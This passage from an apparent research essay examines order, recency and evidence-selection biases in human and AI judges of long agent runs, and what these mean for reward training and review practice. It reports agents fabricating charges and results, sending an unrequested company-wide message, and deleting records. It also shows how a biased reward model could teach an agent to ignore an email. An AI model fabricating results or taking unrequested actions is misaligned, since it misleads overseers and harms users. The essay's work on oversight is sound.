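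People overlooked details, struggled to stay focused and had trouble deciding what to look for. One person thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. He then saw a recording in which it did pick one up, and he gave less weight to falls from then on. His standard therefore depended on what he had already seen, so he might have judged the same pair differently earlier in the session.

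FARPLS addresses each of these problems. It marks important frames in the videos so people can jump to and replay them, and it highlights the features of a recording that are furthest from the average. It starts with pairs that differ in many ways, which helps people form their criteria early. It also monitors attention and consistency and gives feedback on progress.

Lyu and colleagues then had 42 people compare 105 pairs each, some with FARPLS and others with the conventional interface. FARPLS users labeled more consistently and reported noticing more relevant details without a significant increase in mental effort, but they took significantly longer. The interfaces differed in several ways, so the marked frames may not explain all of the improvement. Greater consistency also doesn't establish greater accuracy, because people who replay the same marked moments will tend to agree even when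 the software has marked the wrong ones.

Choosing moments by how unusual they are could fail in this way. If most agents miss the email, software that looks for outliers would mark run Y, where the agent stops to read it. Robot recordings are also easier to summarize in numbers, because a simulator records the position and speed of every joint and object. It is less clear which measurements would show that an office agent has misunderstood its task.

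*PlaylistEval* shows how well people can do when software selects the right moments. Each question is about a collection of about 100 hours of online video and requires evidence from two separate segments of 10 to 30 minutes. For each question, an AI model wrote a correct answer of about 235 words and four worse versions with visual mistakes, such as a wrong color or gesture, that nobody could detect from the transcript. Each pair consists of two of these five answers, and the one with milder errors is supposed to win.

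To check 152 pairs of answers, the researchers had three people judge each pair. The annotators didn't have to watch 100 hours of video, because an AI model searched the two relevant segments and retrieved the key moments for each part of the question and each sentence of the answers. The interface also underlined where the two answers differed. Annotators had to choose one answer and explain their choice in at least 20 words.

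The annotators chose the intended answer in 93.0% of 456 ratings. The majority was right for 147 of the 152 pairs, and all three annotators agreed on 126. They chose answer A 49.8% of the time and answer B 50.2%, which shows no sign of slot bias. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, though, so a small preference for one slot could have gone unnoticed. Such a preference would also rarely show up when most pairs have a clearly correct answer.

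This is a good result, but these people compared two short written answers about long videos, not two long outputs. They could see both answers at once and reread them freely. The underlining reduced the task to checking a few phrases, such as the color of an object. Two agent runs differ almost everywhere, so underlining the differences would mark nearly everything.

The researchers could also select moments unusually reliably because they already knew which two segments contained the evidence. A reviewer of an agent run usually doesn't know this. The comparisons were still slow and expensive, with median times of 7 to 11 minutes depending on the annotator and a cost of about $4.70 to check each pair.

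### AI judges have order effects too

An AI judge can receive both outputs in a single input, without a forty-minute wait or an overnight gap between them. Order might therefore matter less than it does for human judges.

The AI judge in MEDit-Bench, a Gemini model from Google, favored the video it watched first. It compared a professional's edit with an AI model's edit and chose the better one, judging the same edits in both orders. It preferred the professional's edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first but only 20.2% of the time when it came second, a drop of 35.4 percentage points. In the Bradley–Terry model with an order term, this corresponds to a bonus of 0.80 log-odds for the first video.

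Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal an AI judge's order bias. When Ogata and colleagues did this, two runs agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, so a test of repeatability alone would have made the judge look reliable.

Averaging over the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but the judge then prefers the professional edits only 37.9% of the time, while people preferred them 57% of the time. Even if slot bias explained people's entire preference, they would still choose the professional edits 50% of the time without it, so the judge must differ from people in some way other than order. Ogata and colleagues suspect that the judge favors edits by a related model. On individual pairs, with the professional's edit always first, the judge agreed with people 59.9% of the time.

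Some researchers use a stricter rule than averaging and count a win only if the judge prefers the same output in both orders. MEDit-Bench uses this rule for the AI models' edits. It prevents a model from winning through position alone, but it treats a reversal like a loss, so a model looks worse whenever the judge can't decide. A judge that always chose the first video would give every model a score of 0%, whereas averaging would give 50%.

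PlaylistEval also swapped the order of the answers for several AI judges. It reports how often each judge chose the same slot both times and how often it chose slot A overall. From these two figures, the formula from the study of crowd workers can split the same-slot choices into those for slot A and those for slot B.

| AI judge | Same slot both times | A both times | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
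| Qwen-3.8-Max | 14.8% | 12% | 3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 21.6% | 20% | 1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 43% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 49.1% | 44% | 5% |

The last two columns are calculated and approximate. The weaker judges chose the same slot for about half of the pairs. When they were inconsistent, they almost always favored A, whereas random answers would be split evenly between the two slots. The stronger judges were inconsistent much less often, but they usually chose A too when they were. Since A was also the first answer in the prompt, the test can't separate slot bias from an order effect.

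AI judges do not consistently prefer the first output. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles about science. Longer summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons, so the researchers made all the summaries about a tenth as long as their articles, which reduced the figure to 57%. They then showed each pair of these summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position both times for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

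The direction of the bias also depended on whether the article came before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. When the article came last, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.6 times as likely to choose the second summary both times as to choose the first both times. When the article came first, it was 52 times as likely to choose the first summary both times as to choose the second both times.

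The kind of forgetting psychologists describe in people doesn't explain this pattern well. Moving the article reversed the preference for most of the judges, even though the summaries and their order stayed the same. "Recency" in an AI judge may therefore have little in common with recency in a person who has just watched a video, and researchers shouldn't use one to estimate the other.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that the order of the options decides a judge's verdict when the judge can't find a difference in quality. They added an "Equal" option and had the judge assess each criterion before its verdict, which together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But a judge that always answered "Equal" would never disagree with itself, so less disagreement alone doesn't show that the verdicts improved.

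Researchers could let AI judges decide the clear cases and send the close ones to people. Results from Diao and colleagues give this some support. People preferred the video that AI judges scored higher 63% of the time when the judges' average scores differed by less than 0.2 on a five-point scale, and 86% of the time when they differed by at least 0.5. However, people would then judge mainly close calls. Close calls accounted for most of the difference between the two positions in NVIDIA's first collection of chatbot answers, so counterbalancing would still matter.

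### Finding the evidence in a long recording

An AI judge also has to find the relevant moments. Lù and colleagues gave their judges 1,373 computer recordings, with a median of 121 steps, and asked whether each one fulfilled its instruction. In one setup, the judge received every screenshot at once, at reduced size. In the other, it worked as an agent and selected which screenshots to open. The table shows balanced accuracy on the harder recordings.

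| AI judge | Screenshots opened, on average | Choosing what to open | Receiving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.9 | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.4 | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.0 | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 5.6 | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 46.8% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.5 did much better when it chose its own evidence, although it opened only about a tenth as many screenshots as a typical recording contains. Three of the other judges did worse. Gemma 4 31B opened an average of one screenshot per recording, the minimum it was asked to open, and performed no better than chance.

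Lù and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the choice of screenshots, because the software around the model also changed, including its tools and its handling of long inputs. Some of the judges that received everything also got four screenshots merged into one image. The newest of these models came out in April 2026, so current ones may do better.

Judges had the most trouble identifying failures in which the agent completed the work but also did something nobody had asked for. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, called one recording a success even though it ended with an unrequested message to a company-wide channel. Across all such cases, the best judge both rejected the recording and recognized the problem as a harmful side effect only 24% of the time. A judge can check for the requested work fairly easily because the instruction describes it, but an unwanted action could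 be anywhere in the recording.

Searching is even harder in PlaylistEval, where a judge can't process all 100 hours. Software ranks 30-second chunks by their similarity to the question and gives the judge two frames from each of the 64 closest matches, along with the sound or a transcript. Together, these chunks cover 32 minutes of video.

The best AI judge, Gemini-3.7-Flash, chose the intended answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for people. These figures don't fairly compare human and machine judgment, because people saw moments from the correct segments while the AI judges relied on a search of the whole collection. The best search method ranked both correct segments in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions.

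The researchers examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong. In most of them, the judge never received the decisive evidence. The search failed to find it in about 61% of the pairs. In another 15%, the search found the right 30 seconds, but neither of the two frames showed the decisive moment. The judge misread a frame in 6% and reasoned badly about the evidence it had in 16%.

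Better searching solves only part of the problem, though. The accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, rose from 59.5% to 63.9% when it received frames from only the two correct segments, and to 65.9% when it could fetch its own evidence from those segments. Even within an hour of video, the model often failed to find or interpret the right moment.

AI judges are much cheaper than people. One pass of Gemini-3.7-Flash over all 630 pairs cost $21, or about 3 cents per pair. GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per computer recording. At these prices, researchers can easily afford to present every pair in both orders, but that won't recover evidence the search missed.

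### Whoever selects the moments also weights them

A judge who sees only a summary or a set of excerpts gives no weight to what was left out. The problem of how to weight the parts of an output remains, but the person or program that selects what to include now does part of the weighting.

Suppose that an excerpt includes the decisive moment with probability $p$, that judges who see this moment are right with probability $q$, and that the others guess. Their overall accuracy is then

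$$pq + \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.95, accuracy is 77%. But run X looks like the better run to judges who miss its decisive moment, so they don't guess. If they always prefer X, the second term disappears and accuracy falls to 57%.

Forgetting varies from person to person, so one judge might remember the email when the others don't. But if all 20 judges receive the same excerpts and the email isn't among them, none of them can take it into account. They might all agree that X was better, and a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the excerpts had worked.

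A written summary can have the same effect. The AI judge in AgentLens compared runs mainly through written reviews. A reviewer who writes that the agent "submitted the claim successfully" has already answered the judge's question, and may have left out the amount, the email and when it arrived. Asking for a summary of everything that went wrong doesn't guarantee that the email will be mentioned, since the summarizer may not have noticed it.

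The selection is most likely to fail when the mistake is something the agent didn't do. A search for moments related to an expense claim will find receipts and forms, but it may miss an unopened email whose subject line doesn't mention expenses. A better method would also search for unexpected messages and changes to the task, but somebody has to think of this in advance.

Researchers can make the selection less dependent on one person's or program's expectations by having two selectors work independently or by adding random excerpts to the chosen ones. Ten random minutes from a forty-minute recording have a 25% chance of including minute 14. Even if that minute is included, the judge would still have to notice the notification and realize why it matters.

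## What do these biases mean for people who oversee long-running AI agents?

People who oversee agents often have to find a moment like minute 14 without knowing it exists. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. The average run contains 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is almost 49,000 words, or more than three hours of reading. About three-quarters of the tokens come from web pages and search results, so the agent's own decisions are scattered through a lot of other text.

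Four researchers marked the decision at which each run went wrong. For each run, an AI model first proposed likely passages, and one researcher then confirmed, corrected or rejected them. No second person marked any run independently, so we can't tell from the labels how often two people would agree.

### What disagreement between reviewers can show

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, asked 22 graduate students to find the root error in failed runs from tasks such as planning trips and fixing software. The runs averaged 156 steps. The root error was the earliest step that introduced a mistake which mattered to the failure and which the agent never repaired. More than one student marked some of the runs. In 310 pairs of annotations of the same run, the two students named the same step 40.3% of the time, were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more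 than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time.

Other teams found much better agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three people marked the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.91 for tool-use tasks that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding tasks that averaged 120. Length may explain the lower agreement on coding tasks, but code is also harder to follow than a customer's request.

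This disagreement is not by itself evidence of an order or memory bias. Reviewers who remember everything can still disagree about whether a questionable search was a mistake or just bad luck. Agreement doesn't rule out a memory bias either, because two reviewers who have both forgotten the first half of a run can pick the same wrong step. The students judged one run at a time, so the order of two runs could not affect them, and they had the complete history to consult.

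Disagreement alone doesn't show a bias, which would push wrong answers in a consistent direction. If reviewers forget early steps, then when they misidentify the step where an error occurred, they should pick one that is too late more often than too early. But that pattern could also arise because the consequences of an error are easier to see than the error itself. Liang and colleagues make this point about AI auditors, which tend to pick a later step when they read a run only once.

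A reviewer can't rely on the end of a run, or any other single part, to contain the decisive mistake. In the search runs, 45.9% of the critical errors fell in the final third, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly. Qi and colleagues likewise found that critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run. However, the researchers who labeled the search runs may also have marked visible consequences rather than the errors that caused them, and there is no second set of labels to check this against. Even a fairly late error can be far from the end. In LongRCA Bench, where the median run had 145 steps, a median of 48 steps followed the root error, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 did. In the 95 failed runs from the first section, the fault typically entered in the first fifth of the run.

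### From the cause to its first visible sign

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a computer. In one, the agent had to audit a person's subscriptions, write a memo and draft a post about the results. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges. The invented figures went into the saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft post. A reviewer who spots a strange figure in the post and blames the step that wrote it has missed the original error at step 14.

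About four-fifths of the root causes were high-level mistakes, such as misreading a screen, choosing a bad plan or stopping too soon. Agents took a median of 17 steps to detect these mistakes and detected 60% of them only at the final step, though an attentive person might notice them earlier. Simple slips such as a misplaced click usually show up on the next screen.

The delay makes forgetting early steps more harmful. Judging a run as it unfolds helps a judge remember an early mistake only if they recognize it at the time. When the agent skipped the payment profiles, the screen still looked plausible, so a judge would have had no reason to lower their opinion. By step 64 they would have a reason, but they would also need to remember what was on the screen at step 14.

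Later corrections can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded nightly room prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected an unrelated sum in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total wrong. A reviewer who mainly remembers the correction may conclude that the agent was careful.

Reviewers can also give too much weight to mistakes that no longer matter. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found an average of 7.62 errors per run, one of which was critical. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the 331 non-critical errors. Another 6.6% stayed uncorrected but had no effect, for example when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number. The remaining 31.4% persisted to the end.

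People therefore often remember a different mistake best from the one that ruined the run. In the expense-claim example, it is easy to miss that the agent in run X left an email unopened and never corrected this. The agent's fumbling with the form in run Y is memorable, even though it fixed the problem.

A reviewer who finds only the symptom also gives less useful feedback. "The memo uses made-up charges from step 14" helps an agent or a developer fix a run much more than "the post is wrong". Hu and colleagues put agents back into the middle of their own failed runs to see whether they could recover. The three strongest agents recovered in 18% of cases without help, 24% when told that something had gone wrong earlier, and 37% when also told the step, the application and the type of mistake.

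(The same experiments tested what happens when an agent loses sight of the mistake. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots. None of the six recovered a single run when they took over 25 steps after the root cause, although the best of them had managed 18% at 20 steps. This is a limit of the agents' software and doesn't measure human forgetting, which is more gradual. A human reviewer can also scroll back.)

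### How a biased verdict could become a reward

If developers train an agent on biased verdicts, the bias may affect what the agent does. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated judges to test how well training methods cope with human failings. One of them, the "myopic" judge, gives more weight to the end of a clip. It scores a clip of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t,$$

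where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The last step has full weight, and each earlier step has 10% less weight than the one after it. The judge always chooses the clip with the higher score.

An agent might do damage in the first step of a ten-step run, do nothing notable for the next seven steps, and finish well.

| Step | True reward | Weight | Contribution to the score |
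|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.387 | −1.16 |
| 2 to 8 | 0 | 0.430 to 0.810 | 0 |
| 9 | +1 | 0.900 | +0.90 |
| 10 | +1 | 1.000 | +1.00 |
| Total | −1 | | +0.74 |

A second run in which nothing good or bad happens has a true total of 0 and a score of 0. It is the better run, but the myopic judge prefers the first one. In this example, the judge makes this mistake for any $\gamma$ below about 0.953, so even a discount smaller than 10% can cause it.

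Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with each kind of judge and found that learning often suffered when the judge could give wrong answers, either because it flipped 10% of its choices or because it chose partly at random. They plotted the results for the myopic judge but drew no separate conclusion about it, so the study doesn't give a simple figure for how much recency harms training.

Even a clear result might not apply to office agents. The robots' tasks gave a reward at every step, and a robot that walks well at the end of a clip probably walked well throughout. The clips were also only 25 or 50 steps long and came from a large pool of recorded behavior, so a stumble could presumably fall near the start of one clip and near the end of another.

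That last point matters because the usual reward model adds up a reward for each step, without the judge's discount. Suppose that the −3 in the table is a missed email and the two +1s are tidy final screens. If emails always arrive early and tidy screens always come last, the model can reproduce all of the myopic judge's verdicts by giving the missed email a reward of −1.16 and the tidy screens 0.90 and 1.00. It can do this without timestamps, because the content of each screen reveals its place in the run. An agent trained on these rewards would gain 0.74 by ignoring the email if doing so led to the two tidy screens, although it would lose 1 by the true rewards.

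If every kind of event were equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-step clip, each kind would have the same average weight, about 0.65, and the reward model would learn roughly the right proportions between them. Comparisons of whole runs are more likely to distort these proportions, because agents usually read instructions near the beginning and submit results at the end.

Developers could easily overlook the problem because they commonly check a reward model by testing whether it predicts verdicts left out of training. If the same judges gave those verdicts, a model that has learned their bias will pass. Counterbalancing won't reveal the bias either.

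The link from memory bias to training is an inference, because Lee and colleagues' judge is a program and the human evidence for recency comes from studies of television pictures, pain and court cases. Some of those studies also found that the beginning had more influence. If judges give more weight to the beginning, a reward model could instead learn to overvalue a confident start.

The simulation's discount is also unrealistically steep for long runs. With 48 steps after the root error, as in the median LongRCA Bench run, the error would have 0.6% of the weight of the final step. Hamberg and de Ridder's formula for video quality had the same problem with a forty-minute recording. The myopic judge is therefore better for showing how the bias could reach an agent than for estimating its size.

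### When it is right to give the ending more weight

Preferring a good ending is sometimes reasonable. Knox and colleagues ask readers to imagine two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, the car scrapes the wall and escapes. A judge who adds up what happened in each clip should prefer the first, because it contains no damage. Most people would prefer the second, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

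In their model, the preference depends on *regret*, their name for the shortfall from the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V(\text{end})\right].$$

Here $V$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given situation. A clip has low regret if the agent earned a lot during it or ended in a promising situation, relative to where it started. The final situation has its own term because it predicts the rest of the run.

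Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared three-move clips of a delivery van on a grid. When the researchers fitted the weights to these preferences, the reward during the clip had a weight of 1, the value of the final situation 0.94, and the value of the starting situation −0.53. People cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way. They can hardly have forgotten the start of a three-move clip, so memory is a poor explanation for this.

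By the same reasoning, the myopic judge in the ten-step example would be right to prefer the first agent's run if its good finish put that agent in a position to earn 2 more points than the second. The run would then be worth −1 + 2 = 1.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to partial chains of reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people mentally continue an unfinished attempt and judge it by how they expect it to turn out, so a preference can reverse when the judge expects a worse continuation. A training method based on this idea improved results in mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. These results support the method, but they don't directly measure what annotators were imagining.

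This is the best reason not to treat every effect of the ending as a bias, but it has limits when people judge long runs. First, it applies mainly to unfinished runs. As Knox and colleagues note, if two clips start in the same situation, have predictable transitions and run until the task is over, their model gives the same answer as adding up the rewards. There is nothing left to predict from the final situation. The expense claim is one such case if the task ends with the submission. The submitted amount still matters a great deal because it is the result, but a neat last screen deserves no extra credit for being last.

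The argument also supports adding the value of the final situation rather than discounting earlier events. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records at step 1 and then writes an excellent report. The regret formula gives the deletion its full weight of −3 however many steps follow. If the customer will need the records again, the final situation is also worse, which should count against the agent a second time. The myopic judge reduces the harm to −1.16, and would reduce it further in a longer run.

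Finally, judges have to know how good the final situation is. Knox and colleagues tried to make this easy by showing people the van's surroundings, having them practice the task and telling them what every outcome was worth in dollars. They still removed 93 of 143 participants, 58 because of their answers to questions about the task and 35 because they had preferred running into a sheep. On a real computer, a screenshot shows only part of the situation. The last screen of the deletion run shows a finished report but not that records are missing, so judges who use it as a guide to the future lack the most important fact.

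These limits also matter for developers who design agents with the peak-end rule in mind. They could use most of an agent's compute on the moments that users remember best, such as a difficult step and the final message. That might be sensible for a game or a guided tour, where a good memory is much of what the user wants. For an agent that files expense claims, it could raise ratings while leaving less compute for routine reading, where run X went wrong.

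### How to review two long runs

Before reviewing a run, reviewers should write down what a successful one must include, using the instruction and any messages that change the task midway. They can't notice that a step is missing unless they know the agent should have done it. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) examined 225 runs by agents that handle industrial maintenance questions. Of the failures they identified, 38.5% were procedural, meaning that the agent skipped, reordered or made up a required step.

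A program can also list what came in during the run and what the agent changed, such as messages, files and records. For the 22-minute run from the first section, the list of changes would have had only two entries, and a reviewer would have seen the message to the wrong person in seconds. The list should include incoming messages because an email that the agent never opens doesn't appear among its actions.

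While watching, reviewers can keep a short, timestamped log of mistakes. Qi and colleagues had their AI auditor ask whether the agent resolved an error and whether the error had a lasting effect. The auditor counted three kinds of lasting effect: a change that can't be undone, a fault that persists into later steps or the final result, and a repair that took more than half of the run. These questions would work for human reviewers too. The log for the two expense claims might look like this.

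| Run | What happened | Repaired? | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, minute 14 | The agent doesn't open an email about the amount | No | The claim is wrong |
| Y, for ten minutes | The agent fumbles with the form | Yes | Some lost time |
| Y, at the end | The finish is untidy | No | None |

A judge who saw this log would find it hard to prefer X. But the log only helps if the reviewer notices the email, so the list of incoming messages comes first.

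After reaching the end, the reviewer should work backward from the result. For an expense claim, they would ask where the agent got the amount, then whether anything had changed it. Liang and colleagues built an AI auditor that combines three readings of a run. One starts from the requirements and traces each unsupported one back to the decision that caused it, another goes forward through the run, and the third has no set procedure. A final step compares the three reports with the original messages. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this system found the exact critical step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best alternative. The improvement is modest, it may come as much from the extra reading as from working backward, and the readers were AI models. But working backward is particularly useful for people because it takes them to early steps they wouldn't have thought to revisit.

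The reviewer should finish the log for the first run before starting the second, use the same method for both, and decide soon after the second run ends. If the runs are a week apart, rereading the first log and reopening the steps it mentions is safer than relying on an overall impression. Half the reviewers should see each pair in the opposite order, and the researchers should record who saw which order. This balances order effects between the runs, but only the log and the backward reading can help with an early mistake that everyone underweights.

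The form should have a separate question about irreversible harm, and the answer should not be averaged with the other scores. An agent that gets 9 out of 10 on nine stages and 0 on a tenth, in which it deleted the records, averages 8.1, while an agent that did mediocre but harmless work might average 7. Whoever runs the review should decide in advance which harms outweigh any amount of good work.

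For important runs, a second person should review independently and also name the decisive step. Two reviewers can both prefer Y but blame different moments in X, and comparing only their verdicts would miss this. In Zhang and colleagues' project, two experts settled disagreements by returning to the original records. A final check then removed 60 of the 1,200 runs because their labels were ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported. Developers can likewise leave out pairs that remain unclear rather than train on guesses.

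Few teams can do this for every run, so they need a way to choose. AI auditors can suggest where to look, but even the best method in LongRCA Bench named the exact root step only 24.1% of the time. The AI judge in Badave and colleagues' study found hallucinations, such as invented results or steps, in 79.1% of runs, while human reviewers found them in 68.3%. Agreement between the two was moderate (kappa 0.456). A simple flag in that study, which recorded whether the agent had explained itself clearly, detected hallucinations better than the models trained to do so. Given one run with a hallucination and one without, it would rank them correctly about 91% of the time, counting ties as half. Teams could use a flag like this to decide which runs to read first, but they should add some runs at random, because an agent can clearly explain a wrong amount.

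Developers can also test the reward model directly by comparing its total rewards for two versions of a run, one with a mistake near the beginning and the other with the same mistake, causing the same damage, near the end. A model that had learned from the myopic judge might deduct 1.16 points for the early mistake and 3 for the late one. Where a program can check the result, as with the amount on an expense claim, developers can include that check in the reward so that this part of the score doesn't depend on a reviewer's memory.
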